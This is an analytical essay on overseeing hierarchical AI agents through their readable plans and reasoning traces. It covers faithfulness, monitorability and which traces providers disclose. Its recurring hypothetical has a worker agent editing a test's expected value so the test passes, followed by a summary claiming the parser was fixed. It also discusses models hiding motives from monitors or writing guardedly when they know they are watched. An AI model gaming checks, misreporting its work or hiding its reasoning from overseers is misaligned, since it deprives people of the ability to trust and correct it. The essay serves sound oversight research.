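# Readable Plans and Reasoning as a Means of Human Oversight of Hierarchical AI Agents

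## Agents with a planning layer and an acting layer

A hierarchical agent is an AI system in which an upper layer, the planner, sets subgoals and a lower layer, the executor, carries them out. The planner is usually a language model. Given a broad request such as "clean the kitchen", it writes a text plan that tells the executor what to do next. In a robot, the executor is a motor policy, a learned model that outputs joint and gripper movements. In software, it is either a program that operates tools or another language-model agent, which developers call a worker.

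In many of these systems the planner writes its plan in ordinary English, though some planners pass images or vectors of numbers to the executor instead. Because people can read English, researchers have proposed using these plans for human oversight. An overseer (the person responsible for checking the agent and able to stop or correct it) might catch a bad step before the executor carries it out. For this to work, the overseer has to see the plan, understand it and notice when something is wrong. The plan also has to govern what the executor does, and any reasons it contains have to be the real ones.

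### Why builders split the work

The most obvious reason to separate planning from acting is speed. *π0.5* (Black, Brown et al., 2025) describes a household robot from the company Physical Intelligence that receives new target positions for its arms, grippers and wheels 50 times a second. The robot doesn't need to choose between the plate and the cup that often. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter et al., 2025), from the same company, reruns the planner once a second, or immediately if the user speaks, but a plate can slide between one plan and the next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that slow planning and fast corrections of contact can coexist if their outputs stay consistent.

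Another reason to use two levels is that each can learn from the data that suits it. Recordings of mobile robots doing housework are scarce. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of them, and 97.6% of the examples in their first training phase came from elsewhere. The lower level can learn arm movements from recordings of other robots, while the higher level can learn what to do next from web images, hand-written subtask labels and spoken coaching. In the coaching sessions, expert users steered the robot through chores one verbal command at a time. These sessions supplied only about 11% of the high-level examples from mobile robots, yet performance dropped significantly without them.

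Builders also want to reuse skills. In *HELP*, Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues (2025) gave a home robot only three skills: moving to an object, picking it up and putting it somewhere. One language-model agent breaks a request into plain-language subtasks, and a second translates each subtask into calls on those skills, such as `pick_up('pillow', 'floor')`. They say this division lets models with 7 to 13 billion parameters do planning that earlier methods needed models with 100 billion or more to do.

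It is less clear how much the robot gains from writing down the subtask at run time. Shi and colleagues trained a flat policy, with no planner, on the same synthetic data as their two-layer system. When asked to clear only the yellowish things from a table, the flat policy often went back to clearing everything, which is evidence for separating planning from acting. But Black and colleagues tested a version of their robot that had seen subtask labels in training and wrote none while working. It came second only to the full system, ahead of a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks, so a good part of the benefit came from the training data. This is good news for people building such robots, but a problem for anyone hoping to oversee them by reading their subtasks, because the robot can do much of its work without writing any.

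### One cycle of a robot

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and instructions, such as "put away the dishes", to robot actions. Developers make such a model by further training a vision-language model (a language model that has also learned from images) to output movements.

The model first takes in the request, the view from four cameras and the robot's joint positions, and writes a subtask: "pick up the plate". It then runs again with the subtask in place of the request. This time it outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of target positions. A smaller group of weights inside the model, the "action expert", generates the chunk by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. Simple controllers drive the motors towards the targets, with no separate check for collisions. Then the cycle repeats, and at some point the model writes a new subtask. Black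 and colleagues express the arrangement as a product of two probabilities:

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ the user's request, $\hat{\ell}$ the subtask and $a$ the action chunk. The factor that produces the action does not include $\ell$, so the user's words affect the action only through the subtask. This is about as much as an overseer could ask of an architecture. However, the action also depends directly on $o$, which includes the robot's view of the kitchen, and the equation does not show how much the trained model relies on the subtask and how much on that view.

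π0.5 uses one model for both layers. Hi Robot uses two, both tuned from the same small vision-language model, and Shi and colleagues regard even that separation as inessential: they suggest merging the two in future work. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), also pairs two models, and its example has more levels. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and writes "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The executor breaks this into pieces lasting a few seconds, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and sometimes goes down to "close the gripper".

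Those finer steps belong to a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model generates before its plan or answer. In this robot, the executor also generates a reasoning trace before a movement. The request "Show me the plan" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean the line about luggage or the line about the gripper.

Because the layers are separate, the team could also sort failures by layer. On long tasks, the system failed 22% of the time. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points, ending a subtask too early or too late for 4, and the executor's own failures for 9. With a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the planner, the failure rate was 44.5%, and bad planning accounted for 25.5 points. Someone checking that planner's instructions against the request would have had many errors to catch. Shi and colleagues also saw bad planning when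 they used GPT-4o as the planner and it issued the command "pick up bermuda triangle". But in the better Gemini system, more than half of the failures happened after the planner had issued an acceptable instruction.

### One cycle of a coding system

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried a single layer of agents before adopting two. Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the first version gave all agents equal status and let them claim tasks in a shared file, with locks to stop two agents from taking the same task. Agents held locks too long or never released them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents kept to small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts.

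The design that worked has planners, workers and a judge. Planners explore the code and write tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker picks up one task, finishes it and pushes its changes to the shared code, without coordinating with other workers or considering the whole project. At the end of the cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Cursor set this system to build a web browser from scratch, an experiment that Fortune (2026) covered that January. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later version that coordinated many thousands of agents.

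The worker's narrow view matters to anyone reading the plans because the worker starts from a written task. A condition that was obvious to the planner may not reach the worker if the task omits it.

Anthropic uses the same pattern for research questions, with a lead agent that delegates to subagents working in parallel. In an explanation quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says the lead agent saves its plan to memory because the system cuts off earlier text past 200,000 tokens (word fragments), and the plan would otherwise be lost. The saved plan is therefore useful to the agent's work even if no person reads it.

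| System | Planner | Executor | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (Black and colleagues) | writes a subtask | same model, with extra weights for movement | one |
| Hi Robot (Shi and colleagues) | vision-language model | vision-language-action model | two, from the same base |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 (*Gemini Robotics 1.5*) | vision-language model tuned for physical tasks | vision-language-action model with its own reasoning trace | two |
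| HELP (Korchemnyi and colleagues) | language-model agent | second agent that writes pseudocode, plus fixed skills | typically one set of weights in both language roles |
| Cursor's coding system (Lin) | planner agents | worker agents | chosen separately for each role |

### Instructions, reasons and accounts

So far "plan" has meant an instruction. Agents also produce rationales, which give the reasons for a plan, and accounts of finished work. These can look alike, and a single reasoning trace may contain all three, so the distinction applies to sentences more than to documents.

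In Hi Robot, the planner's output can include a remark for the user along with the command. Software plays the remark through a speaker and deletes it from the text before the executor receives the rest, so the robot's movement doesn't depend on the remark. Suppose the remark is "Sure, no pickles" and the command is "pick up the pickles". The arm would go for the pickles despite the false remark. Anyone in the room could watch the command being carried out, and an error in it would show up in the sandwich.

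An instruction is tested by what follows from it, whereas a rationale is a report and can be false with no visible effect. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation without identifying what the recommendation is based on.

The same sentence can guide an action or only describe it, depending on when the model generates it. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues trained a single model to output both a sentence about its next move and the move itself. A sentence such as "move object slightly towards the left" can influence the movement only if the model generates it first. Otherwise, it describes a movement that is already fixed. A person reading only the sentence can't tell which order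 produced it. The movements were slightly more accurate when they came first, but the evidence is weak. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the expert's direction, the movement-first version scored about 0.04 and the sentence-first version about 0.01.

An account of finished work is also a report, but it is usually easier to check than a rationale because the work leaves results that someone can inspect. If an agent reports that the cup is on the shelf, someone can look at the shelf. Gao and colleagues insist on this kind of check for robots, because completion depends on physical effects, which a plausible description does not establish. A rationale concerns how the model arrived at a decision, and inspecting the results of the work cannot settle that.

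### Before, during and after

An overseer can approve the plan before the agent acts, monitor the agent while it runs, or audit the records and results afterwards. The system's speed largely determines which of these is realistic.

Approval offers the most protection in theory, because the agent has not yet acted. It suits a plan that someone can read in one sitting and that will stay in place for a while, but not the output of Hi Robot's planner, which can issue sixty commands a minute. Mirsky and colleagues also note that repeated approval requests burden people, and that escalating a decision achieves little when the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

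Watching works better when the robot is in the same room. When a user tells Hi Robot "that's not trash," it replans at once and puts down the bowl it had picked up. In one run in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a water bottle slips out of a humanoid's right hand, and the next line of the trace switches to the left hand. An onlooker reading the trace can anticipate the recovery. But by the time a worrying line appears, the action may already be under way.

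When hundreds of coding agents work for a week, most oversight will have to be done by audit. Cursor also had its agents move its own code from one web framework to another. The move took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. Lin reports that the resulting code was passing the automated checks but still needed careful review.

### The edited test

For example, suppose a developer asks an orchestrator, the usual name for a planner in software, to make a failing test pass. A test is a short program that runs some code and compares the output with an expected value. The orchestrator writes, "fix the date parser, then run the tests". The date parser is the code that turns text like "3 March" into a date. A worker opens the test instead of the parser and changes the expected value to whatever the broken parser produces. It then runs the tests, and they pass.

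Lin describes nothing this specific, but he says that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models Cursor tried, tended to stop early and "take shortcuts when convenient".

Someone who read the plan would know what the orchestrator asked for. That has some value, because she could have refused if the orchestrator had written "change the expected value in the test". But she would not know what the worker did, because the plan was complete before the worker started. If she had approval rights, she would reasonably have approved the instruction, since it is exactly what a careful engineer might have written.

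Watching the orchestrator's messages during the run would not have helped her much either, because she needed to see which file the worker opened. Afterwards she might get a summary such as "date parser fixed, all tests pass", in which only the claim about the tests is true. A list of the changed lines would expose the edit in seconds if she looked at it, but she may well not look when the job has changed hundreds of thousands of lines.

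A reader also can't tell from the plan why the orchestrator chose the parser. The orchestrator may have traced the fault there, or it may have already decided in its reasoning that the test was the easier target and mentioned the parser only because that is the kind of thing one writes in a task description.

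## The argument that readable plans make an agent overseeable

The case for overseeing agents through their text developed in 2022 and 2023, before most of the systems described above existed. Two practices in use at the time leave a record in English. Language models did better on hard problems when they wrote out intermediate steps, and programmers had found that they could turn a model into an agent by feeding its written plans back to it.

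Some proponents wanted people to read the agent's plan, and others wanted them to read the reasoning behind it. The two proposals rest on different assumptions.

### Agents designed to be read

Shapiro, Li and colleagues (2023) present the most elaborate design in *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities*. Their Autonomous Cognitive Entity, or ACE, has six layers, and each layer sends instructions only to the one directly below. They illustrate it with an imaginary household robot called Jeeves.

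| Layer | What it does | In Jeeves |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirational | holds the agent's principles and mission | serve the family, unless this conflicts with principles such as reducing suffering |
| Global Strategy | fits the mission to the circumstances | notice the clutter and the family's reaction, and decide to tidy |
| Agent Model | tracks what the agent can and can't do | can wash dishes, can't repair wiring |
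| Executive Function | writes a project plan with tasks, risks and tests of success | draw up a tidying routine |
| Cognitive Control | picks the next task and switches when one keeps failing | order the chores around the family and the battery |
| Task Prosecution | acts, and signals success or failure | vacuum, mop, fold clothes |

The principles at the top are in a plain-text document, which Shapiro and colleagues call a constitution. They prefer text to training the principles into a model's weights because people can read text, many models can share it, and training can leave a model with goals its developers didn't intend. They also say that in the rest of the system "communication between layers is transparent", which should make the agent easier to interpret and correct.

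The Aspirational Layer, which is itself built from language models, is the regular reader of this traffic. It monitors the other layers and intervenes when the agent strays from its principles. But only significant information travels upwards, so something has to filter the traffic before it reaches the top layer.

The edited test from the previous section would probably go undetected. Task Prosecution checks its own work by comparing the outcome with the one Executive Function specified. If Executive Function specified passing tests, a worker that had changed the expected value would signal success, and the signal would be correct by that standard. The messages between layers could all be in clear English and still omit the edit.

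Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had implemented the full model. They drew its layers from existing research and industry practice, and they proposed tests, including user studies of transparency. ACE describes in detail how an agent could produce readable text, but it provides no evidence about how well anyone could oversee the agent by reading it.

A simpler argument from the same year applies to any agent made by scaffolding, which is ordinary software that sends prompts to a language model and uses the answers to build further prompts. For example, a program might give the model a goal, ask for a plan, and hand each step to a fresh copy of the model. According to this argument, a language model on its own only continues text, so the goal-seeking comes from the program, which keeps the goal and subgoals in English. People can therefore read and edit what the agent is working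 towards. On this view, such an agent is "transparent by construction" because a programmer typed in its goals, so nobody has to work them out from its weights.

This depends on where the goal-seeking comes from. Developers can also produce an agent by rewarding a model for results during training. A model trained that way may pursue goals that nobody wrote down. Inside a readable scaffold, it could even have an incentive to misrepresent its thoughts. The argument therefore came with advice to train models to give helpful and truthful answers to small questions, and to avoid training them on how well they achieve large outcomes.

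Developers did not take the advice, and they now routinely train models on success at long tasks. Orchestrators still send their workers subgoals in English, but those subgoals are no longer good evidence that the agent has no other goals.

Another worry was that if developers tune the whole scaffold for results, the messages between its parts may drift away from ordinary English towards something more compact. Proponents replied that developers could restrict the search to designs that people can read, and accept some loss of performance. This might work, but it depends on developers being willing to accept that loss, and proponents presented no experiment to show how large it would be.

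Eric Drexler's role architectures, also from 2023, require less. Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, suggested dividing a large task among AI systems, with separate systems to propose plans, evaluate them, carry them out and revise them. AI systems explain the options, and people choose which plan to pursue. Each system works on a bounded task, and the chosen plan is carried out in small steps so that one mistake does little damage.

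In Drexler's view, people don't need to follow how the models came up with a plan. The models may even exchange messages that no human can read, since human designers don't do all their work in sentences either. People need a plan that names concrete actions and an explanation that holds up under criticism. This too was an untested proposal. Cursor's planners, workers and judge now divide the work in a roughly similar way, but an agent decides whether to continue, whereas Drexler wanted people to make the choices.

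### Oversight of the reasoning itself

Lanham, an engineer who had moved into AI safety research, wanted to oversee the reasoning that Drexler was willing to leave unread. In August 2022 she proposed making a language model think out loud and checking its reasoning before acting on its answer. An automated tool would scan the text for signs of problems such as deception or power-seeking. If it found any, it would block the action and raise an alarm.

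For this to work, Lanham argued, researchers would need tests of whether written reasoning is authentic, models that pass those tests, and a way to oversee the resulting reasoning. For the second, she suggested using models with fewer layers, which can do less computation between one word and the next and so should depend more on what they write. Developers could also train a second network to guess the final answer from the model's internal state partway through, and penalise the model whenever the guess was right. This would discourage the model from settling on an answer early and then writing reasoning that played no part in it.

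Lanham also considered training models to produce reasoning that people approve of, but she warned that they might learn to hide their reasoning instead.

One objection to Lanham's proposal is that a model could cause harm it never thinks about. People have unintentionally driven many species to extinction by clearing forests or spraying pesticides for other reasons. If an AI system did harm in the same way, its reasoning would contain nothing for an overseer to disapprove of, and the overseer would have to predict the plan's consequences herself. Lanham replied that she was trying to prevent only one kind of failure, in which a model reasons its way to something people would reject. That seems a fair answer, but overseers would still have a lot to work out even if the model's reasoning were perfectly honest.

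At that stage, her tests gave only qualitative evidence. The follow-up, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), summarises two Anthropic papers that measured faithfulness quantitatively. Models sometimes relied on their written reasoning and sometimes ignored it, depending on the task and model size. This work tested the first of Lanham's requirements, though on models answering questions, with no executor to carry out a plan.

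*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to reflect its actual reasoning. The first is theoretical. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to output the next piece of text, so a sufficiently complicated computation has to pass through the text. The second is an observation that models tend to write out their plans and often fail when told to leave something out of their reasoning.

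The first reason applies only to hard problems, and many of the things an overseer would like to catch are easy. Changing the expected value in a test takes very little thought, so an orchestrator could decide to do it without writing anything down, though planning a long deception might well require text.

### Five premises

Put together, the proposals rest on five premises:

1. The overseer can see the text and follow it.
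2. The plan governs the action.
3. The stated reasons are the real ones.
4. All this stays true when developers train the model further, and when the model has information that someone is reading.
5. A reader notices what is wrong in time to act.

Premise 2 requires that changing the plan changes the action, and that the action is the one the plan described. The worker that edited the test met the first requirement, since its instructions from the orchestrator led it to work on the date problem. It failed the second because the plan did not describe editing the test.

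Premise 4 is about whether the other premises continue to hold. A developer could establish premises 1 to 3 by careful measurement in March, then train the model for better results in April, and the March measurements might no longer apply. Laboratory measurements might also not apply in deployment if the model writes frankly in the laboratory but more guardedly once its prompt mentions a monitor.

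Not every proposal needs all five premises. Drexler's doesn't need premise 3, because a person choosing between plans judges what the plans would do and whether the explanation is sound. Lanham's does need it, because a tool that scans for deceptive reasoning is useless if the model writes down different reasoning from what it actually uses. The scaffolding argument relies on building an agent with no goals except the ones in the text, which is meant to make premise 3 true by design.

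### Bad plans and bad motives

The premises support two conclusions. One is that an overseer can catch a bad plan. The other is that she can catch a bad motive behind an acceptable plan, where the motive is whatever in the planner's computation caused it to choose that plan. People who say that readable plans make agents overseeable often don't specify which conclusion they mean.

An overseer can catch a bad plan without relying on premise 3. Suppose the orchestrator openly tells a worker to change the expected value and says the old one is out of date. The overseer can look up the correct value and refuse the instruction without knowing whether that reason played any part in the orchestrator's computation. She needs to see the plan, understand it and object in time, and her refusal has to stop the worker.

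In the original example, the plan was fine, but premise 2 failed. An honest account of the orchestrator's reasons would not have helped either, because the orchestrator's request may have matched its actual goal.

Suppose the instruction is the same, but the orchestrator has predicted that a worker under pressure to get the tests passing will probably edit the test, and has chosen its wording with that in mind. The overseer could learn this from the reasoning trace if it appears there. If the trace includes only the explanation that the parser looks like the source of the fault, she sees a sensible plan with a sensible reason and has no grounds for refusing it. To catch the motive, she needs both premise 3 to hold and access to the trace, since the instruction alone would look the same with or without it.

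The motive behind an acceptable plan still matters, partly because plans leave things out. An orchestrator that is trying to repair the parser and one that is trying to get a passing result may write the same instruction but react differently when the worker reports that the parser is hard to fix. An accurate account of the motive would help the overseer predict many later plans, beyond the one she is checking.

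But overseers who check a model's reasoning for bad motives still need to read its plans, because the model can cause harm it never considered. Suppose the orchestrator writes "remove support for the old date format" in its plan, but the company's invoices still use that format. The trace contains no bad motive, because the invoices never came up. Only someone who knows the invoices use that format can catch the problem, and only by reading the plan.

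### Multiplying the links

Some made-up numbers show how quickly the premises add up to a demanding requirement. Suppose that a planner has a bad motive, and that the overseer has a 0.9 chance of being able to see and follow its text. If she can, there is a 0.9 chance that the plan governs the action. If both hold, there is a 0.8 chance that the stated reasons are the real ones. And if all three hold, there is a 0.6 chance that she notices the problem in time. The chance that the whole chain holds is

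$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \approx 0.39$$

These numbers are invented and don't describe any real agent. Their product shows that the chain can be more likely to fail than hold even when each link will probably hold.

The calculation also shows that improving the reader's chance of noticing a problem would help more than improving the stated reasons. Raising that chance from 0.6 to 0.9, with the reasons left as they are, would bring the result to 0.58. Making the reasons perfectly reliable would bring it to only 0.49. The chance of catching a bad plan, which doesn't depend on the stated reasons, is also 0.49 if she is no better at spotting bad instructions than bad motives. She probably is better, since she can see the bad instruction itself.

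Premise 4 has no probability of its own because further training could lower any of the four probabilities, or several together. A model that has learned to keep its reasons out of the text may also have learned to write plans that look routine. Each probability therefore has to be conditional on the earlier ones. If the failures tend to occur together, multiplying figures from four separate studies would give the wrong answer.

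For the same reason, reading more plans helps less than one might hope. If the chance of detection were independent for each plan, an overseer who read ten plans with the same bad motive behind them would have a better than 99% chance of catching it at least once. But a planner that never writes its motive down won't reveal it in any of the ten.

The product includes only what she catches by reading the text. She might still find the edited test in the list of changed lines, even if every link in the chain had failed.

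### A published chain, and the link it lacks

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out a similar chain for reasoning traces. Davies and Bearman want AI developers to publish one measurement for each link, so that outsiders can see whether this kind of oversight is getting weaker. They have some reason to worry, since OpenAI itself reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

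| Condition in Davies and Bearman | What developers would disclose | Nearest premise |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning text exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | access for qualified outsiders to the raw text and relevant details of the model's architecture | 1, and support for 3 |
| The text is in readable human language | a legibility score from 0 to 4 | 1 |
| The text reflects the actual computation | scores on several kinds of faithfulness test | 3 |
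| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | the share of harmful behaviours that evade it | 5 |
| The text adds something to watching actions alone | the gain in detection from reading the text | none |

Davies and Bearman don't claim that the list is exhaustive, but every failure they found in the literature violates at least one of the conditions. Because the conditions build on one another, a single fault can show up in several measurements, so Davies and Bearman suggest looking for the earliest condition that fails. For example, if a monitor's detection rate and the legibility score fall together, replacing the monitor may not help.

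OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have between them reported all five measurements, but no single company currently reports all five. They also measure them in different ways, which makes the results difficult to compare.

Premise 4 is not a separate step in this chain. Davies and Bearman address it by asking for faithfulness scores before and after the later stages of training. They also recommend tracking how well a model can reshape its reasoning text on purpose, since it would probably need that ability to mislead a monitor deliberately.

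Their last condition usefully adds the question of whether reading the text is worth the effort, since the five premises concern only whether it works. In the edited-test case, an overseer with time to read either the plan or the list of changed lines, but not both, should read the changes. The text is more useful when the actions are ambiguous, or when she has to decide before the agent has acted.

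The chain lacks premise 2, which is understandable because Davies and Bearman consider the reasoning of a single model, which produces both the trace and whatever follows it. A hierarchical agent also has an executor. Even if all five conditions held for the orchestrator, with a trace that is necessary, legible and faithful and a monitor that reads it well, the executor could still edit the test.

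If the worker is a language model, it also has a reasoning trace, and an overseer could apply the same five conditions to it. For an agent with hundreds of workers, the overseer would then have hundreds of traces to check. A robot's motor policy may not write anything, in which case the overseer has to watch the robot's arm to see whether the policy is following the plan.

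## Which text the overseer gets to read

The first of the five premises has two parts. Visibility is whether the overseer receives any of the agent's text, and legibility is how easily a person can follow it. Suppose the orchestrator from the edited-test example writes "changing the expected value would be quicker" in its reasoning trace. That sentence is easy to follow, but the overseer never reads it if the company running the model returns an empty field in place of the trace. If she receives the whole trace but the sentence is "exp-val swap, seam holds, go green", she has to guess what it means.

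In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use "visibility" to mean only that a trace is disclosed. A visible trace can still be inaccurate, incomplete or unhelpful to an overseer. They also criticize researchers for studying raw traces, summaries and explanations written for users, calling them all reasoning, and drawing conclusions as if they were interchangeable.

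### Four tiers of access

Li and colleagues separate them into four tiers of access, ordered by closeness to the model's computation. The last column below gives hypothetical examples of what an overseer might get from the worker that edited the test.

| Tier | What it contains | After the edited test |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs | nothing in words |
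| II. Raw reasoning trace | all the text the model generated before its answer | "The expected value might be out of date. I haven't checked. Changing it would make the test pass." |
| III. Processed trace | a summary or a filtered version of the raw trace | "Found that the expected value was out of date and corrected it." |
| IV. User-facing explanation | the explanation in an interface or report | "The date tests now pass." |

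Each step down the table can lose or add information. People can't read activations unaided. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect whether the activations encode a particular thing, but they must first decide what to look for. People can read the raw trace because it is in words, but it may misdescribe the computation.

A provider that summarises the raw trace may remove the hedges, abandoned attempts and self-corrections that an overseer would need to judge how sure the model was. The summary may also overstate how coherent the reasoning was, or include claims that the raw trace doesn't support. In the table, the summary omits "I haven't checked" and uses "found" to describe a discovery that the worker never made. Someone reading only the summary has less reason to open the test file. The user-facing explanation may differ even more from the trace, because the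 company may shape it to be clear, to comply with its policies or to persuade. The explanation in the table is true but doesn't mention the expected value.

Li and colleagues ran experiments only on the first two tiers, using open-weight models. They argue that losses occur in the lower tiers, but leave testing this to future work. The argument is plausible, but it provides no estimate of how often a real summary drops an important hedge.

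### What the providers return

An overseer who builds an agent on a commercial model can read only the tier of text the provider offers. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw trace, only a summary or an empty field. The default is a summary for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, but an empty field for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and all the Claude 5 models, where developers have to request the summary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, so the default has moved over successive generations from full reasoning to a summary and then to an empty field.

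OpenAI has a similar policy for the models it hosts. According to its *Reasoning models*, a guide written around GPT-5.5, developers can't get the raw reasoning and receive a summary only if they request one. OpenAI may also require an organisation to complete verification first. Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to other companies' models, documents the same summary option, using GPT-6 Astra as an example. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries as optional, and its Japanese counterpart, *Gemini が考えています*, states that Gemini returns only the final output by default.

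Models with downloadable weights are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies hosting the model to return its raw trace unless the developer opts out, and says OpenAI's own hosted models won't return theirs for now. OpenRouter connects developers to many companies' models, and its documentation page *Reasoning Tokens* says most providers return reasoning text.

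| Provider and models | Default | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | summary, if reasoning is on | empty field |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Claude 5 models | empty field | summary, or short progress updates |
| OpenAI: hosted reasoning models | no reasoning text | summary |
| Google: Gemini | final output only | summary |
| OpenAI: gpt-oss | raw trace | no reasoning text |

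Davies and Bearman mention two reasons for companies to withhold reasoning traces. Competitors could train their own models on the traces, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic says it leaves the reasoning field empty so that the answer starts to appear sooner, since the server doesn't have to send the reasoning first. The model still generates the reasoning, and the customer pays for it.

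When a developer requests a summary from Anthropic, a different model writes it, and the model that did the reasoning never sees the summary. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the "key ideas", but a hedge may not count as a key idea. If a summary and an action seem to disagree, the overseer can't tell whether the summariser made a mistake or the original reasoning also disagreed with the action. She also can't reliably avoid the summariser by telling the model to write its reasoning into its answer, because several of the newer Claude models may refuse.

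The progress updates are more promising for coding agents. These are short notes that some models write between tool calls, a feature still in beta. One of Anthropic's examples ends "Editing auth.py to add the refresh call." If the worker in the edited-test case had written "editing the date test to match the parser", the overseer would have had the fact she needed just before the edit.

All these settings apply to reasoning traces. The orchestrator's instruction to its worker and the worker's tool calls are ordinary output, so a developer who keeps logs has both in full. An outside overseer can therefore check for bad plans using complete text, but to look for a bad motive she has to rely on another model's summary of the trace, which is available only if someone has switched it on.

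### What outsiders can verify

The providers can read the raw traces, but outsiders depend heavily on what the providers choose to publish. The audit by Davies and Bearman found that no developer disclosed all five indicators. It gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind full marks only for the gain in detection from reading the trace, and partial marks for outside access, legibility, faithfulness and the monitor's detection rate. A partial mark typically means the company covered a single domain or method, published the result in a research paper instead of the document released with the model, or gave summaries instead of raw data.

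Developers can give outsiders access to raw traces, though. In a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, participating developers shared internal models and their raw traces under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access when a specific safety question justifies it. Davies and Bearman worked from public documents and want evaluators with deeper access, possibly working inside the companies, to repeat the audit. They don't ask for public release of the traces because of the risks of copying and dangerous content.

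### When the words stop being ordinary

Getting the raw trace doesn't help much if it has drifted from ordinary language. Davies and Bearman cite work by Schoen and colleagues, who saw frontier models depart from standard English and use words in ways that seem unnatural to humans. When OpenAI published a report on agents that had misbehaved, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from the subagents' traces, presumably because most readers could not have followed the originals. A reader who depends on the interpretation is back at the third tier, even though the raw trace is on the same page.

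The first version of the disclosure proposal, by Davies and Oliver Guest, measured drift by the proportion of a trace that counts as human language. Davies and Bearman replaced this with a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). The change makes sense, because a trace made up entirely of English words with private meanings could have scored well on the old measure. Under the new one, developers would calibrate a language model against human ratings, then use it to grade traces from tasks that the overseen model solved. The grader would assess whether a person with the same language skills as the user could follow the reasoning without help. Developers would then report the average score for each type of task.

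An average score can hide the traces that matter most. If 95% of traces score 4 and the other 5% score 0, the average is 3.8, which looks reassuring. Leaving out failed tasks could also hide problems, since an overseer may particularly want to read what a model wrote when it was stuck.

A good legibility score also doesn't mean that a model is easy to oversee. Google DeepMind, which already reports legibility in line with the proposed measure, calls the traces of Gemini 4 Argon legible and informative but says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

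The evidence so far concerns reasoning traces, but the worry from 2023 was about the messages between an agent's parts. A legibility score for traces would not show drift in those messages. Developers could apply the same scale to an orchestrator's instructions, and outsiders could check those scores more easily because they already have the text.

### Layers that exchange vectors

Some builders prefer robots that reason without words. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that generates up to two "continuous thoughts", which are vectors (lists of numbers), before it moves. An encoder compresses each thought into a code of 128 numbers, and a decoder expands it again. The part of the model that generates movement uses the result to produce the next 16 actions, in four chunks of four. The model never turns the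 thoughts into text. The paper cites three other robot models from 2026 that plan in vectors or similarly compact states.

Wu and colleagues wanted the vectors to keep some of the virtues of language, including that someone else can use them. During training, they therefore pass the codes to a second copy of the model, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first copy's. This copy has to decode them and predict the right actions, so training penalises codes that only the original model can use. Wu and colleagues call the resulting medium "shareable" and "verifiable", but the verifier is another copy of the robot model, and a person gets nothing to read.

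The robot's average success rose from 58% with π0.5 to 64% on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks that alters the objects, their positions, the wording of the request or the goal. Nearly all the gain came from tasks with objects in new positions, where success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%, and tasks with altered goals, where it rose from 24.8% to 37.1%. In tests on physical robots, Wu and colleagues report gains over π0.5 in subtask success of 40.4% on a two-armed robot and 26.3% on a mobile one, though the two-armed robot had only ten attempts at each task.

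Removing the continuous thoughts lowered the robot's success when objects were moved and when goals were altered, so they do seem to help. But none of the four ablations (tests in which the researchers remove one component) replaces the continuous thoughts with written reasoning. The results therefore show that this robot benefits from some intermediate reasoning, but not how much of the benefit depends on that reasoning being in vectors.

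A person can look at a plot of the robot's thoughts. Wu and colleagues draw the thoughts as a path using principal component analysis, a standard method for reducing long vectors to a few dimensions. In one test, the robot had to pick up green socks, and the path looked different depending on whether the socks started on the left or the right. When someone threw the socks from left to right partway through, the path began in the left-hand pattern and ended near the right-hand one. In another test, people threw various objects into an empty workspace, and the path stayed in place until the green socks appeared.

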